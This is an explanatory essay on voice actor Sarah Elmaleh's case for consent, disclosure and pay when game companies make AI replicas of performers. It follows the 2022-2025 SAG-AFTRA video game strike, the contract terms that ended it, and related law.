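# Sarah Elmaleh's Case for Consent, Disclosure and Pay for AI Replicas of Performers

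## Sarah Elmaleh and the video game performers' strike

Sarah Elmaleh is an American voice actor and voice director who works mainly in video games. She chaired the negotiating committee of SAG-AFTRA, the US union of screen actors, voice actors, stunt performers and broadcasters, through a contract dispute with large game companies that ran from 2022 to 2025. By the end, the dispute was almost entirely about AI, and in particular whether a company that builds a software copy of a performer's voice or movement must tell the performer, ask first, and pay. Elmaleh argued that it must do all three. The union struck for more than ten months over the terms, and its members ratified a contract with AI protections in July 2025.

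### An actor in an unpaid post

Elmaleh started out voicing mods, the unofficial add-ons that fans build for existing games, and then worked in independent games, most visibly *Gone Home* (2013). She later had parts in big-budget games, including *Gears 5* and *Halo Infinite*. For *Anthem* she did performance capture, which records an actor's body as well as their voice. She also directs other actors, on projects ranging from the small *Goodbye Volcano High* to *Fortnite* and *Call of Duty*. In a 2023 interview with Kotaku, she compared game performers to flight attendants, her late mother's profession. She said employers' contracts focus mainly on the material a worker produces, while a union contract focuses on what it takes to work safely and sustainably.

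Chairing the committee is volunteer work. In GamesBeat's *How SAG-AFTRA union views AI and gaming negotiations*, from March 2024, Elmaleh said she runs the committee's debates, helps decide on the waivers that individual productions request, and leads the performers' side of contract negotiations. The proposals grow out of meetings where members discuss wages and working conditions. The two sides deliberated separately and exchanged offers through lawyers, so Elmaleh did not bargain with the companies directly. She said this left her knowing less than she wanted about the companies' plans for AI, so she could not tailor the proposals to those plans.

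The staff negotiators held the formal powers. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland is the union's national executive director and chief negotiator, and Ray Rodriguez, its chief contracts officer, led the video game talks. Crabtree-Ireland called the strike under authority delegated by the union's National Board and on the committee's unanimous advice, according to SAG-AFTRA's announcement, *A.I. Protections Remain the Sticking Point*. He later suspended it with the committee's "advice and consent", according to the notice that Graphic Policy (2025) reprinted as *The SAG-AFTRA Video Game Strike has been Suspended*. Elmaleh's authority came from having worked as both a performer and a director, and from having to earn her living under the resulting contract. This gives her testimony about the work some weight, but it also gives her a stake in the outcome.

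### The contract and the companies

The Interactive Media Agreement (IMA) is the union's main contract for performers in video games. It covers more than 2,500 people, according to the union's count in ABC News' *Video game performers will go on strike over artificial intelligence concerns*, though other reports give 2,600. That is under two percent of the union's roughly 160,000 members. Voice actors are the best-known group, but the contract also covers motion capture and stunt performers, stunt coordinators, singers, dancers, puppeteers and background performers. The previous version expired in November 2022 and contained no AI protections. It came out of an 11-month strike that began in October 2016 and won bonus payments for voice and performance capture work.

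Ten companies bargained together on the other side. The best known were Electronic Arts, Activision, Take-Two, WB Games, Insomniac Games and Disney's character-voice division. The other four were Blindlight, VoiceWorks Productions, Llama Productions (a subsidiary of Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*) and Formosa Interactive, which supplies audio work for other firms' games. Audrey Cooling spoke for the group in public.

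Rodriguez told Marszal (2024), in *Video game makers see actors as AI 'data,' says union on strike*, that the companies had appointed no full-time negotiators and were "absolutely obsessed with secrecy". This is one side's account of the other, but it fits Elmaleh's complaint that she had to write rules for uses nobody would describe to her.

### Generative AI and digital replicas

The union and the employers agreed closely on what generative AI is. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Interactive* (2024), a union bulletin on the contract for lower-budget games, defines it as the subset of AI that learns patterns from data and produces content based on them, with ChatGPT and Midjourney as examples. The employers used nearly the same words in their final AI proposal of May 2025, which SAG-AFTRA (2025) posted online. Both definitions leave out "traditional" AI, which is software that developers program for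 a specific function, such as animating a character.

A digital replica is a digital version of a performer's voice or likeness that can produce performances the person never gave. Suppose an actor spends two days recording the lines of a town guard. A year later, the studio adds a flooded bridge to the game and wants the guard to warn travelers about it. The studio could call the actor back, or it could create a replica by training a model on the old recordings and use it to generate the warning from typed text in the actor's voice. Replaying an old line or cleaning the hiss off it would not involve a replica, because neither creates a new performance. The 2025 contract makes roughly the same distinction by excluding noise reduction and pitch adjustment from its replica rules, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*.

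The guard is an easy case because he has one actor and one recognizable voice. The hardest part of the dispute became how far the term should extend beyond such cases, especially to the people who supply a character's movement.

### From the first talks to ratification

Negotiations opened in October 2022. In September 2023, the companies told Kotaku that the parties had tentative agreements on over half of the proposals. They had not yet agreed on wages. The union wanted raises of 11 percent in the first year and 4 percent in each of the next two, while the companies offered 5, 4 and 3 percent. Rodriguez already considered AI a more important issue than money. The 2016 strike had been about residuals, the further payments an actor can receive after the session fee, but he said these are "irrelevant if you've been replaced by a machine".

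On September 24, 2023, members authorized a strike with a 98.32 percent yes vote. Such a vote allows the leadership to call a strike if talks fail, and it is partly a bargaining move. Elmaleh told GamesBeat the following March that the authorization alone had produced some movement from the companies. She said the parties had by then resolved most of the other issues and were at a standstill on AI.

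The standstill lasted until July 25, 2024, when Crabtree-Ireland called the strike, starting at 12:01 the next morning. Cooling replied that the companies had agreed to 24 of 25 proposals. She said in LAist's *Video game performers strike over AI* that their AI offer required "consent and fair compensation to all performers working under the IMA".

The count is probably accurate, since Elmaleh had called AI the last sticking point four months earlier. But it understates how far apart the two sides were, because the twenty-fifth proposal was a whole chapter of the contract. In SAG-AFTRA's *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals on Artificial Intelligence*, the committee compared the two AI proposals under eight headings, from the definition of a replica to the use of replicas during strikes, and listed differences under every one. The words "all performers" also hid a disagreement about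 who counted as a performer. Elmaleh told LAist that the companies did not regard people who act out movement as performers.

Within a week of the strike call, hundreds of strikers were picketing outside the Warner Bros. studio lot in Burbank. Some work continued because any company that accepted the union's AI terms could sign an interim agreement and keep hiring. Talks with the main group of companies moved slowly. In a March 2025 letter to SAG-AFTRA members, Crabtree-Ireland and Elmaleh warned them not to believe the companies' suggestion that a deal was close. They wrote that the two sides were still "frustratingly far apart" on AI.

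Three months later, on June 9, 2025, the parties reached a tentative agreement. Crabtree-Ireland suspended the strike at noon Pacific time on June 11, after 320 days, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Suspends Video Game Strike After 320 Days*. Members ratified the contract on July 9 by 95.04 percent to 4.96. GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI* reports that the contract requires consent and disclosure for the use of digital replicas and lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike. It also raised minimum pay by 15.17 percent immediately, with three further raises of 3 percent to follow. It runs to the end of October 2028.

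The 95 percent vote was for a package that included a large raise, and it came after most of a year in which the biggest employers' games had been off limits, so it doesn't show what members thought of the AI clauses alone. The union's leaders were measured about what they had won. Fran Drescher, then the president, called it "important progress", and Crabtree-Ireland said the union would keep building protections as uses of the technology settle.

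### The claim of July 2024

Elmaleh made her case in interviews, press releases, a letter and comparison charts, which differ in how much they reveal about her own thinking. The interviews run from September 2023 to July 2025, when she told Reuters that AI had been "the centerpiece of our proposal package", in remarks that Allwork.Space (2025) published under the title *Video Game Actors Win AI Safeguards In Landmark Deal, Ending Strike*. The long GamesBeat interview of March 2024 is the most useful, because in it she thinks aloud and admits doubts. Her press release statements are shorter and more combative. The March 2025 letter has two signatories and does not show who wrote which sentence. The committee, which opposed the employers, wrote the comparison charts collectively and paraphrased the employers' position in them to persuade members.

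Elmaleh made the argument most compactly at the press conference where SAG-AFTRA announced the strike, in a statement the union later printed in its magazine. She said that whatever AI system a company uses, "if your performance is being replicated, you deserve access to essential information". She added that performers also deserve to give or refuse consent and need to be paid properly. She called these terms fair and feasible, and said anything less was exploitation.

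Elmaleh argued that if a company replicates someone's performance, it owes that person information about the use, a free choice to agree or refuse, and proper pay. Ten months before the strike, she had already given Kotaku the same three requirements as "transparency, consent, and compensation".

The condition covers an act and does not specify the technology. Elmaleh had explained in March that software and terminology would keep changing, so she preferred to focus on the act of "creating material that derives from an actor without the actor present". She said "Fingers crossed" about whether this would make the rule last, and did not claim to know.

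The conditional does not forbid replicas either. A performer who knows what the replica is for, agrees to it and is properly paid has no complaint under it. Elmaleh herself does not much like the technology. She told GamesBeat that she was more "allergic" to it than some of her colleagues and would judge each use, and each developer, case by case. But she also cited a poll by the National Association of Voice Actors in which respondents split almost evenly on their openness to AI, and she saw it as her job to build a framework for all of them. A conditional rule lets each performer decide, while a ban would have overruled about half of those respondents.

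It is more demanding in another respect, since a company must meet all three duties of consent, disclosure and pay. A company that pays generously must still ask the performer first, and a signature is not enough if the company hid what it was asking for. Calling every such shortfall "exploitation" is a strong claim that needs more argument than a press statement can hold. Whether the terms are fair is a moral question, but the claim that they are "feasible" needs factual evidence that game companies can make games under them. The obvious place to look is the companies that signed interim agreements.

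The employers never rejected Elmaleh's conditional outright. Cooling promised consent and fair compensation in reply, which are two of the three duties. The employers' proposal at the time also required some disclosure before a company made a replica, but it left out several things the union wanted performers to know, including whether the company would blend their voice with someone else's. On the day of the strike, Elmaleh acknowledged that the employers were offering something when she described their provisions to TheWrap and other reporters as "partially but dangerously incomplete". A company could accept every word of her sentence and still owe performers very little if it read "performance" and "replicated" narrowly enough.

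## Why consent depends on disclosure

Elmaleh puts disclosure first among the three duties because she thinks consent is worth little without it. "Transparency creates an opportunity for meaningful consent," she told GamesBeat in March 2024, contrasting this with partial or misled consent. Her reasons come from how actors record game dialogue.

### The moment in the booth

Game actors already take jobs knowing little about the project, and they don't get scripts in advance. Elmaleh called this a "calculated risk". In her account, it is tolerable because actors can still object to a line when they first see it in the recording booth, either as artists or as people from a particular background. The actor and director then work out a solution, which may spare both the actor and the game embarrassment.

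A replica removes the actor's chance to object to a line while recording it. Suppose the writers give a town guard an insult aimed at refugees from across the river. An actor in the booth might balk at it or suggest a different line. If the studio types the insult into a voice model, no actor is there to object. Elmaleh said this leaves performers with a "much wider and maybe more consequential risk window", by which she seems to mean everything that could go wrong between agreeing to a job and hearing the result. To make up for this, she said, the company should share as much information as it can, so that the actor can decide whether to take the risk. A contract can then "recapture that conversation and make it a contractual obligation", though she added "as much as we can".

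The argument has four steps:

1. Actors agree to game work knowing little about it.
2. This is acceptable partly because they can object to a line when they record it.
3. A replica produces lines without the actor, so the actor loses that chance.
4. If agreeing is to mean as much as it did before, the company must supply information beforehand and bind itself in writing to the use it described.

The second step probably overstates how much protection actors have in the recording booth. A newcomer hired for a single day may not feel able to refuse a line, and Kotaku described actors recording with barely any context for their scenes. But this objection hardly helps the companies, because it implies that actors had too little information to begin with.

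The fourth step has a bigger gap. In the booth, an actor objects to a particular line. A description written months earlier covers a type of role, and it won't mention an insult that nobody has written yet. The closest substitute would be to send the actor each generated line for approval, but the proposals Elmaleh's committee published in March 2025 did not include that.

When a company hires an actor in person, it can choose whether to disclose facts such as the game's genre and whether the part involves profanity, sexual or violent content, or racial slurs. According to the comparison chart that SAG-AFTRA published on March 11, 2025, the company must disclose these facts when it uses a replica, "to account for the loss of agency over your performance". This requirement turns Elmaleh's argument about the booth into a contract term, and the employers had tentatively agreed to it.

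Elmaleh raised a related worry with Kotaku six months before the GamesBeat interview. She said companies might obtain AI rights by "burying that language in a rider" (an extra document attached to an employment contract) that actors would struggle to understand or even notice. She found this especially troubling because the technology can make people say things they "maybe wouldn't say".

Clearer wording would help an actor who misses the clause, but it would do less for one who spots it on the morning of the session and could lose the job by objecting. That actor needs a rule about when the company may ask for consent. The union sought a rule that would stop a company from obtaining consent, when it first hired a performer, to use a replica in other games.

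### Disclosure, consent and the report

Elmaleh uses "transparency" to mean both what a company says before it uses a replica and what it reports afterward, with consent coming in between. Performers need the disclosure first because otherwise they would be agreeing to something unknown. Their consent must also be required, because disclosure alone doesn't let them stop the use.

Describing a use in advance and getting the actor's consent are not enough. A company could describe a guard who gives directions, obtain a signature, and then use the voice for a torture scene. The actor might never find out, because a large game can hold hundreds of hours of play. Elmaleh's committee made this point about game size in SAG-AFTRA's *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025). In the letter to members that she co-signed that March, SAG-AFTRA complained that once performers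 had consented to a use, the companies "refuse to tell you what they actually did with it".

A report is not enough on its own either, because it arrives after the game is out, when money is about the only remedy left. Both sides had already agreed that an arbitrator hearing a dispute over these clauses could award only monetary damages.

The union also cannot independently check replica use. SAG-AFTRA told members in its bulletin on the lower-budget contract that outsiders cannot track this use automatically. The contract therefore requires the employer to mention a planned replica at the audition or the job offer, whichever comes first. After release, the employer must describe the final use and cooperate if the union asks for more information.

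### Four test cases

Real-time generation is the hardest case for the booth argument, because even the company doesn't know what the replica will say until a player hears it. The company can still disclose that it plans to use real-time generation, what kind of game it is making, and what limits it will put on the output. Elmaleh told GamesBeat that she would want to see a developer's "guardrails" and "scope" before trusting it. But the March 2025 proposals only required a company to disclose whether it would use real-time generation and the general facts about the game, not any limits on what the replica could say.

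The union tried to limit the risk by limiting how long consent lasts. In March 2025, it proposed that consent to real-time generation should last five years from release and then need renewal, while the employers wanted it to last forever. By May 2, the union's committee had given way, accepting that companies might find it too difficult and costly to switch the feature off. It asked instead for the clause to expire with the contract, leaving existing deals in force. An actor who consents on these terms accepts a risk that nobody can describe very precisely. Elmaleh's principle allows that if the company is candid about it, but the actor has much less protection than in a recording booth.

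A performer who has died cannot consent. GamesBeat's interviewer raised the case of an actor whose family was paid when a company used AI to recreate the actor's voice. Elmaleh replied that the estate or another authorized representative would be in the "consent pipeline", so the company would still have agreement from "someone who would be impacted".

This justification differs from the one she gave for living actors. An heir can weigh the money and the effect on the actor's reputation, but can only guess whether the actor would have spoken the line. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025) reports that, under the 2025 deal, consent a performer gave while alive continues after death unless the performer limited it at the start. If the performer gave no consent, the company must ask the representative or the union. The default favors the company, although the surviving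 consent should cover only the use the company originally described.

In March 2025, both sides' drafts required fresh consent for each new game and barred companies from obtaining it at the first hiring. By May 2, the committee had conceded an exception for franchises. A company hiring someone for a game that it identified as part of a franchise could obtain consent for the other games at the same time, if it gave a reasonably specific description and negotiated pay for each game. Slator reports that the final deal includes a franchise exception.

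The exception fits badly with Elmaleh's argument. A sequel may be years away and have no script, so any description of it will be either vague or a guess. The company can also ask for consent at hiring, when refusing is hardest. And on May 2 the two sides still hadn't agreed on how to define a franchise. Slator reports that consent lapses if the use stops matching the description. This safeguard helps when the description is specific, but almost any use will match a vague one.

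The contract goes further for pre-production material, such as temporary dialogue and rough versions of scenes developers make while planning a game. If a performer has worked on a franchise, the company can use their replica for this material without asking, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025). This permission does not cover anything released to the public or unrelated productions.

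The likely harm is smaller here because players never hear the result. Still, the committee argued that companies should always tell performers and get their consent. It also pointed out that during a strike, a company would otherwise have to find another person to stand in.

Better disclosure can't solve the problem of replicas being used during a strike. An actor may know everything about a use and gladly agree to it, then join a strike six months later while the replica is still used to produce lines. In March 2025, the employers proposed to suspend consent only on games subject to the strike. They could keep using replicas on other games, where human actors decide for themselves whether to accept a session, and could continue real-time generation on all games, including those being struck.

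The employers' April 30 offer let performers suspend consent on those other games as well, but only if they repaid part of the money. The committee objected that people would have to pay to avoid strikebreaking. The employers' position has some merit, since a company that has paid for material has a fair claim to either the material or a refund. Their final offer, which SAG-AFTRA posted as *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025), let a company finish generating material it had already paid for.

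Slator describes the final strike rule as suspending consent automatically, while GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract* describes it as letting performers suspend consent. Both may be right, because the employers' final offer made suspension automatic on struck games and optional on others. Slator also reports an exception for replicas that a company has already built into a game for real-time generation. A strike does not entitle performers to withdraw consent for these, so the replicas can keep producing new dialogue while the performers are on strike.

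### Tracking, secrecy and opaque models

The employers' main objection to reports was practical. In their March 2025 draft, they said they were "not presently able to provide all of the usage information" the union wanted. They offered to study whether reporting was feasible and, in the meantime, to make "commercially reasonable efforts" when somebody asked. The committee replied that the companies could not give an example of such an effort.

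The objection was weak for voices, because the employers had already agreed to pay for voice replicas by the number of lines generated, and they couldn't calculate that pay without counting the lines. It was stronger for movement, because the companies said they lose track of performances during development, except for voice work and the visual performances in cinematic scenes. The union made some allowance for this by asking for only an annual total of lines from real-time generation. By May 9, the employers had also shifted their position, and their final offer included a report to the performer within 90 days of a game's release.

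Game companies also keep unannounced projects secret, and a detailed description of a role could reveal a plot. The union and the companies had dealt with a version of this problem in the agreement that members ratified in November 2017, which required companies to disclose a project's code name and genre (SAG-AFTRA, 2017). With a code name, an actor can ask sensible questions without learning which sequel the company is making. Companies can also use non-disclosure agreements, which the 2025 proposals expressly allowed for some replicas.

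The case for disclosure to the affected performer doesn't depend on assuming bad motives, though Elmaleh is suspicious of secrecy. She told GamesBeat that companies willing to talk to the union tend to be the better ones, and that if a company is evasive, "maybe what you're hiding is not so fantastic". Evasiveness is weak evidence of this, because a studio guarding an unannounced game looks much the same from outside as one concealing a bad use of AI. In the same interview, Elmaleh declined to discuss her own conversations with AI companies until they became public, so she evidently accepts some secrecy herself.

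GamesBeat's interviewer asked Elmaleh how developers could disclose what is in their models if they don't know themselves. An OpenAI executive, for example, had said she did not know whether the company's training data included YouTube videos. Elmaleh contrasted these models with older procedural generation, in which software assembles game content from a known set of material. With the new models, she said, "we're losing our ability to track what's inside this thing", and she thought this deserved scrutiny. She left it to courts and legislators to decide what companies may put into a model.

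That is only a partial answer, but her principle can still be applied when a studio replicates a particular performer. A studio that builds a replica of the guard's actor from two days of recordings knows whose voice it used, which game the replica is for, and which lines it generated. Disclosure is harder when a general model produces a voice resembling somebody whose recordings may or may not have been in its training data. The company could honestly disclose everything it knows, and the performer still wouldn't know whether their recordings were used.

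### The Replica Studios deal

Union members also complained about disclosure in January 2024, when SAG-AFTRA announced an agreement with Replica Studios, an AI voice company. The agreement allowed Replica to make and license copies of members' voices for games. According to Anime News Network, it required informed consent and safe storage, and it let performers opt out of continued use in new works. Several voice actors expressed concern about the agreement and how the union had reached it.

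The union responded by publishing a large set of documents. Game Developer reported that the union stressed the deal was a one-year experiment, with rules for deleting replicas when a project or contract ended. The union also acknowledged that the terms would inform the talks with the large game companies, so even members who never intended to work with Replica had reason to care about the terms.

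When GamesBeat asked about the uproar two months later, Elmaleh said the problem was "just the communication around it". Members were paying close attention to AI, she said, and "the fact it was a surprise at all set off alarms". She said her committee of working game performers had deliberated on the deal. She also said the controversy stopped growing once the union released the full agreement and explained how it had come about, which she took as a sign that the contract was protective and reasonable.

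The quiet doesn't establish that, because people stop protesting for many reasons, including that the deal is already done. Elmaleh was also brisk about the members' grievance that they had learned the terms only after others had settled them, which resembles her own complaint against the companies. An important difference is that the union's signature did not put anybody's voice into Replica's system, and each performer still had to consent individually. The members objected to how the union had made policy on their behalf, which is a reasonable objection even if the policy is good.

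### What the contract and the law require

According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the full contract, the 2022-2028 Memorandum of Agreement, is consistent with the summary the union gave members before the vote. Consent must be in clear and conspicuous writing, in either a separate document or a specifically signed rider. Companies can therefore still use riders, but they can no longer rely on one signature for a whole bundle of papers.

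The company must also give a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. The description must state whether the replica will generate dialogue in real time and whether the part involves material such as profanity or racial slurs. Slator also lists the genre, the size of the role, and whether the performer would be returning to an earlier character. By its May 2 draft, the union had dropped its demand for disclosure of voice blending.

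Elmaleh's side gained less on the usage report. The committee wanted companies to describe how they had used the replica, arguing that what a company had a character do matters more than what the character was like. In their final offer, the employers promised a description of the characters and of how the company had calculated the pay. Frankfurt Kurnit describes the contract's report in much the same way. The guard's actor should therefore learn that a replica voiced the guard, and probably how many lines it produced, but may have to play the game to find the insult about refugees. The lower-budget contract is stronger on this point because it requires a statement of the final use.

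California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, also uses the standard of a "reasonably specific description". A contract term that lets a company replace a performer's in-person work with a replica is unenforceable if it lacks such a description and the performer had neither a lawyer negotiating the terms nor a union contract addressing replicas. The IMA now addresses replicas, so the statute probably adds little for people working under it. It matters more to a non-union actor who signs a vague rider without a lawyer.

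The proposed federal NO FAKES Act would reach further, because it would give people rights over digital replicas of their voice and likeness even where they have no contract with the company. Representative María Elvira Salazar introduced it in the House on April 9, 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee (U.S. Congress, 2025). A Senate bill, S. 4591, shares some of its language and covers "highly realistic" representations that are "readily identifiable" as a person's voice or likeness. These descriptions are based on the text of both bills as introduced.

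Under the contract, someone still has to notice a breach. Shortly before voting closed in July 2025, Elmaleh told AP (2025) that applying the new rules would require members to know what to look for and to report "things that look fishy or that are actually violations". The usage report will help them when a company admits to making a replica. A company that never asked for consent is unlikely to send one, so the performer, a colleague or a fan has to recognize the voice in the finished game.

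## Pay, replacement and the case for a union contract

Elmaleh bases her demand for pay on the value that an actor's performance gives to generated material. If value comes from the performance, she told GamesBeat, it is "carried through when you create more material from that performance", even though the actor is absent. The town guard's new warning about the flooded bridge is useful to the studio because it sounds like a character players already know, and it does so because an actor spent two days in a booth working out how he talks.

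The fee a studio paid for those two days bought a particular set of lines, and the studio would have had to hire the actor again to get more. The industry also had a precedent for paying twice. Under the existing IMA, a company that moved a performance from one game into another owed the performer a further 125 to 135 percent of their total pay, according to SAG-AFTRA's March 2025 comparison chart. Elmaleh's principle extends this extra payment from reused material to new material.

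The principle doesn't determine how much the performer should get. The guard's warning also depends partly on the writer, the engineers and the popularity of the game. Elmaleh seems to have recognized that this was the least settled part of her case. She told GamesBeat that pay would probably need more adapting than any other part of the contract as production methods change.

### Displacement and the extra arm

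Elmaleh fears that performers will supply the material for their own replacement. Before the strike, she said in ABC News' *Hollywood's video game actors want to avoid a strike* that their work could become "grist for the mill that displaces us". She said a company did not have to call performers back or tell them what it had made from the recordings.

She contrasted this with a replica that works like a "prosthetic extension of yourself", a metaphor she was still trying out. If the performer knows about the use, agrees to it and gets paid, the replica is in effect an extra arm. More work gets done, and the value returns to the performer it came from.

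Her best example is vocal work that is physically painful. GamesBeat's interviewer suggested using AI for the hundred versions of a scream that a long game might need. Elmaleh called this "vocal stunt work" and said that some actors don't take such jobs because of the physical risk. A "digital stunt double" could do the screaming while the actor played the rest of the part, and she had heard from actors who wanted this. SAG-AFTRA's *Tiered Budget Independent Interactive Media Agreement 2025 Rate Sheet* (2025) limits vocally stressful sessions to two hours, for the same pay as an ordinary four-hour session.

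Elmaleh is wary of the technology and loves recording and directing these sounds herself, but she wanted the rules to serve actors who would rather leave them to the stunt double. Other performers, who now get jobs partly because they are willing to scream for two hours, would lose that advantage.

The comparison of a replica to an extra arm also depends on the replica's price. If a replica costs much less than a session with the actor, a company has a reason to use it instead, and the actor starts to lose work.

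### What the formulas would have paid

By March 2025, the two sides had agreed on a rate for voice lines that a replica generates while a game is in production. The company would pay scale, the union minimum for a session, for every 300 lines or part of 300. For 1,000 lines, it would make four payments, three for the first 900 and one for the remaining 100. A line averages ten words, or it can be a single sound such as a scream.

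This pay depends on the amount of material, not on how well the game sells. Whether it removes the financial reason to use a replica depends on how much an actor would have recorded in person. If an actor would have needed two sessions to record 300 lines, or about 3,000 words, the replica halves the fee.

Real-time generation is harder to price because nobody knows in advance how much the character will say. The committee gave the example of "100 lines or a million lines". At the ordinary rate, the performer would receive one payment for 100 lines and 3,334 payments for a million.

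Both sides proposed a flat minimum of five times scale, but the union wanted it paid for each year of use and the employers wanted to pay it once. Over ten years, that would come to 50 scale payments under the union's proposal and five under the employers'. The committee put the employers' offer at $500 a year over that period, which implies scale of about $1,000 and totals of $50,000 under the union's proposal and $5,000 under the employers'. If a game closed within a year, performers would have earned the same under either proposal. The two sides disagreed about who should benefit when a game keeps running, as many online games do.

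### The buyout dispute

The employers also wanted a buyout, a single payment for unlimited use. In March, they proposed the same minimum of five times scale for unlimited dialogue in a game. On April 30, 2025, they offered a minimum of six times scale for three years of unlimited replica dialogue, or unlimited visual performance in cinematic scenes, in one game. The company could renew for another three years at the same price.

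Six session fees would have been a raise for many performers, since the committee estimated that most work fewer than about seven sessions under the contract. But in its response of May 2, SAG-AFTRA pointed out that the companies didn't have to offer the buyout to anyone. A company would offer it only when paying by use would cost more. Counting one scale payment for each session's worth of material, as the committee did, the effect within a single three-year period would look like this:

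| Sessions' worth of replica work | Scale payments by use | Scale payments if the company can choose a buyout |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 40 | 40 | 6 |
| 70 | 70 | 6 |

The committee said leads and some movement performers work 40 or 70 sessions on a game. The six-times figure was a minimum, so performers could ask for more, but the committee thought only those with exceptional leverage would get more.

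This argument assumes that companies can estimate their needs fairly well. A studio that bought unlimited use and then cut the character would overpay. But the company would know far more than the actor about the script and schedule, so most mistakes would probably not favor the actor.

The employers justified the buyout by saying that some uses are hard to track. The committee accepted that this might be true of real-time generation and of movement outside cinematic scenes. It asked why companies couldn't pay by use for dialogue and cinematics, which they do track, and said it got no answer. The employers dropped the buyout in their final offer of May 9, which SAG-AFTRA posted online.

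### The final rates

The 2025 contract kept the agreed rate for ordinary voice replicas, a session fee for every 300 lines, according to Slator. For real-time generation, GamesBeat reports a minimum of 7.5 times scale. The committee had given up on annual payments by May 2, so at that minimum, ten years of use would bring a performer 7.5 times scale in total. That is 50 percent more than the employers offered in March, but 85 percent less than the union had asked for.

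At the ordinary rate, 7.5 payments would cover about 2,250 lines. A talkative character in a popular online game could generate that many on its first day, and the performer would earn nothing more for any lines after that. This part of the contract departs most from Elmaleh's idea that performers should keep receiving value.

For visual replicas, the two sides had agreed on scale for each day the performer would have worked in person. The company estimates the number of days in good faith, using "objective criteria". In March, the committee wanted performers to receive a list of completed shots after each day's work so that they could check the estimate. The employers refused, and their final offer doesn't require such a list.

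That offer also set a single scale payment for using a replica in a game's pre-production material, and it counted replica work toward the bonuses performers earn for working several sessions. A company that reused a recorded physical performance in another of its games would owe 125 percent of scale for each original session, or 135 percent if it paid more than 90 days after the session. In March, the employers had offered 100 and 110 percent.

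Replicas made mainly from material outside the IMA have no minimum rate except for real-time generation, according to Davis+Gilbert.

### Why a union contract

An actor could ask for all of this alone, but a company that offers everyone the same terms can usually find someone else who will sign, so an actor who refuses alone loses the job without affecting the company. If all the performers refuse together, the company has to negotiate or do without them.

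Elmaleh told Kotaku that union contracts "insert humanity into this contract process and protect it with enforceable terms". In her GamesBeat interview, she described independent games where actors work without such terms and often just send an invoice. She said "the worst that could happen right now is quite bad" for actors who work this way, since a recording made without a contract can be turned into a replica with no rules on its use.

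The union enforces its contracts. In its March 2025 chart, it said its claims department settles millions of dollars' worth of claims a year across all of them. A day player who suspects that a studio has undercounted replica lines is unlikely to hire a lawyer over one session fee, but the union can pursue the claim.

Elmaleh also called unions a "counter-force" to changes that aren't "geared toward the individual sustainability of a career". She thought games themselves get worse when experienced people burn out or leave for steadier work. This applies to developers as much as actors, and game developers were discussing unions of their own when she spoke.

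She also told Kotaku that the union exists to say that "we have a chance to dictate what our society looks like". She said people often assume that once a use of technology is possible it will happen, and she rejected that idea.

The buyout is good evidence for a modest version of this claim. The employers were still asking for it on April 30 but had dropped it by May 9, because of bargaining rather than any change in the technology. It is much less clear that a contract covering about 2,500 performers can determine what society looks like, because companies that never sign it can use the same tools.

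Elmaleh said in WYSU's *Performers and video game companies reach deal that ends nearly yearlong strike* that even some companies that normally hire union actors had advertised game roles under a commercials contract to get around the strike. Performers in the same report feared that the disruption to the industry had been "cataclysmic" and would last for months. Striking together gave performers more bargaining power than any of them had alone, but many lost work.

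### Whether the terms were feasible

Elmaleh argued that companies could work under the union's AI terms and pointed out that many had already signed them. In a March 2025 letter, she and Crabtree-Ireland called the terms "clearly feasible" and counted more than 160 games under the union's "interim and independent agreements". That spring, the union's magazine reported more than 200, a figure that SAG-AFTRA said included titles under its separate contract for lower-budget games. In June, WYSU reported that 49 companies had signed interim agreements covering more than 120 games. The June figure is probably lower because it leaves out games under the lower-budget contract, which the other two figures include.

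Elmaleh told WYSU that many employers were "more than willing" to provide the protections. The numbers support her claim and make it hard to argue that no serious company could accept such terms. According to the letter, total earnings on these projects had exceeded those on games the strike didn't affect, so the signed agreements had led to substantial paid work.

But a studio could sign a contract with replica rules and never make a replica. A studio that had no plans to use AI gave up very little by agreeing to pay for it, and in return it could hire union actors whom its struck competitors could not. None of the counts measure how many games used a replica, reported the use and paid the performer. A finished game would be better evidence if its developer had done all three and would do so again.

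The large companies' signatures are stronger evidence, because they had resisted for so long and were more likely to want replicas. When the deal came, Cooling praised its "industry-leading AI provisions requiring transparency, consent and compensation", the same three words Elmaleh used, in the same order. By then, the union had conceded annual payment and several other demands, so the deal suggests that the compromise is workable but doesn't show that the original proposals were.

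Small studios also complain that they can't afford actors at all. When GamesBeat raised this, Elmaleh, who had worked with developers at every budget level, said the idea that actors are too expensive "kind of confuses me". She doubted that any independent studio would have to use AI to make its game, and thought the decision depended more on how much the developer valued performance and collaboration.

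The union took costs more seriously. SAG-AFTRA says in its *Tiered Budget Independent Interactive Media Agreement FAQs* that independent developers wanted to hire its members but could not afford the main contract. Elmaleh's committee helped write the cheaper alternative, which originally covered budgets from $250,000 to $15 million, according to the union's announcement. The upper limit has since risen to $30 million.

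The 2025 session rates run from $363.75 for the smallest of these games to $881.50 for the largest. Twenty sessions at the lowest rate cost $7,275, or about 3 percent of a $250,000 budget, before benefit contributions and studio time. That seems affordable for a game with a modest script. A hundred sessions for a fully voiced role-playing game would cost nearly 15 percent of the same budget, and the developer might reasonably choose text instead. An AI voice doesn't take an actor's job if the developer would realistically have used only text without it.

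### The actors nobody hires

Instead of casting an actor as the town guard, the studio could prompt a general voice model for a gruff, middle-aged man and use the output. It would then have no performer to inform, ask or pay, so it would satisfy Elmaleh's principle without spending anything on actors. This is the most serious gap in her case, because it affects people her three duties don't cover.

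Studios are most likely to replace actors with AI in minor roles. Scott Lambright, who has voiced monsters and background characters, told ABC News that actors learn the craft in these roles and gain the confidence for bigger ones. If studios use AI for the guards and shopkeepers, they may still hire actors for the leads, but fewer people will have had the chance to become good enough to play them.

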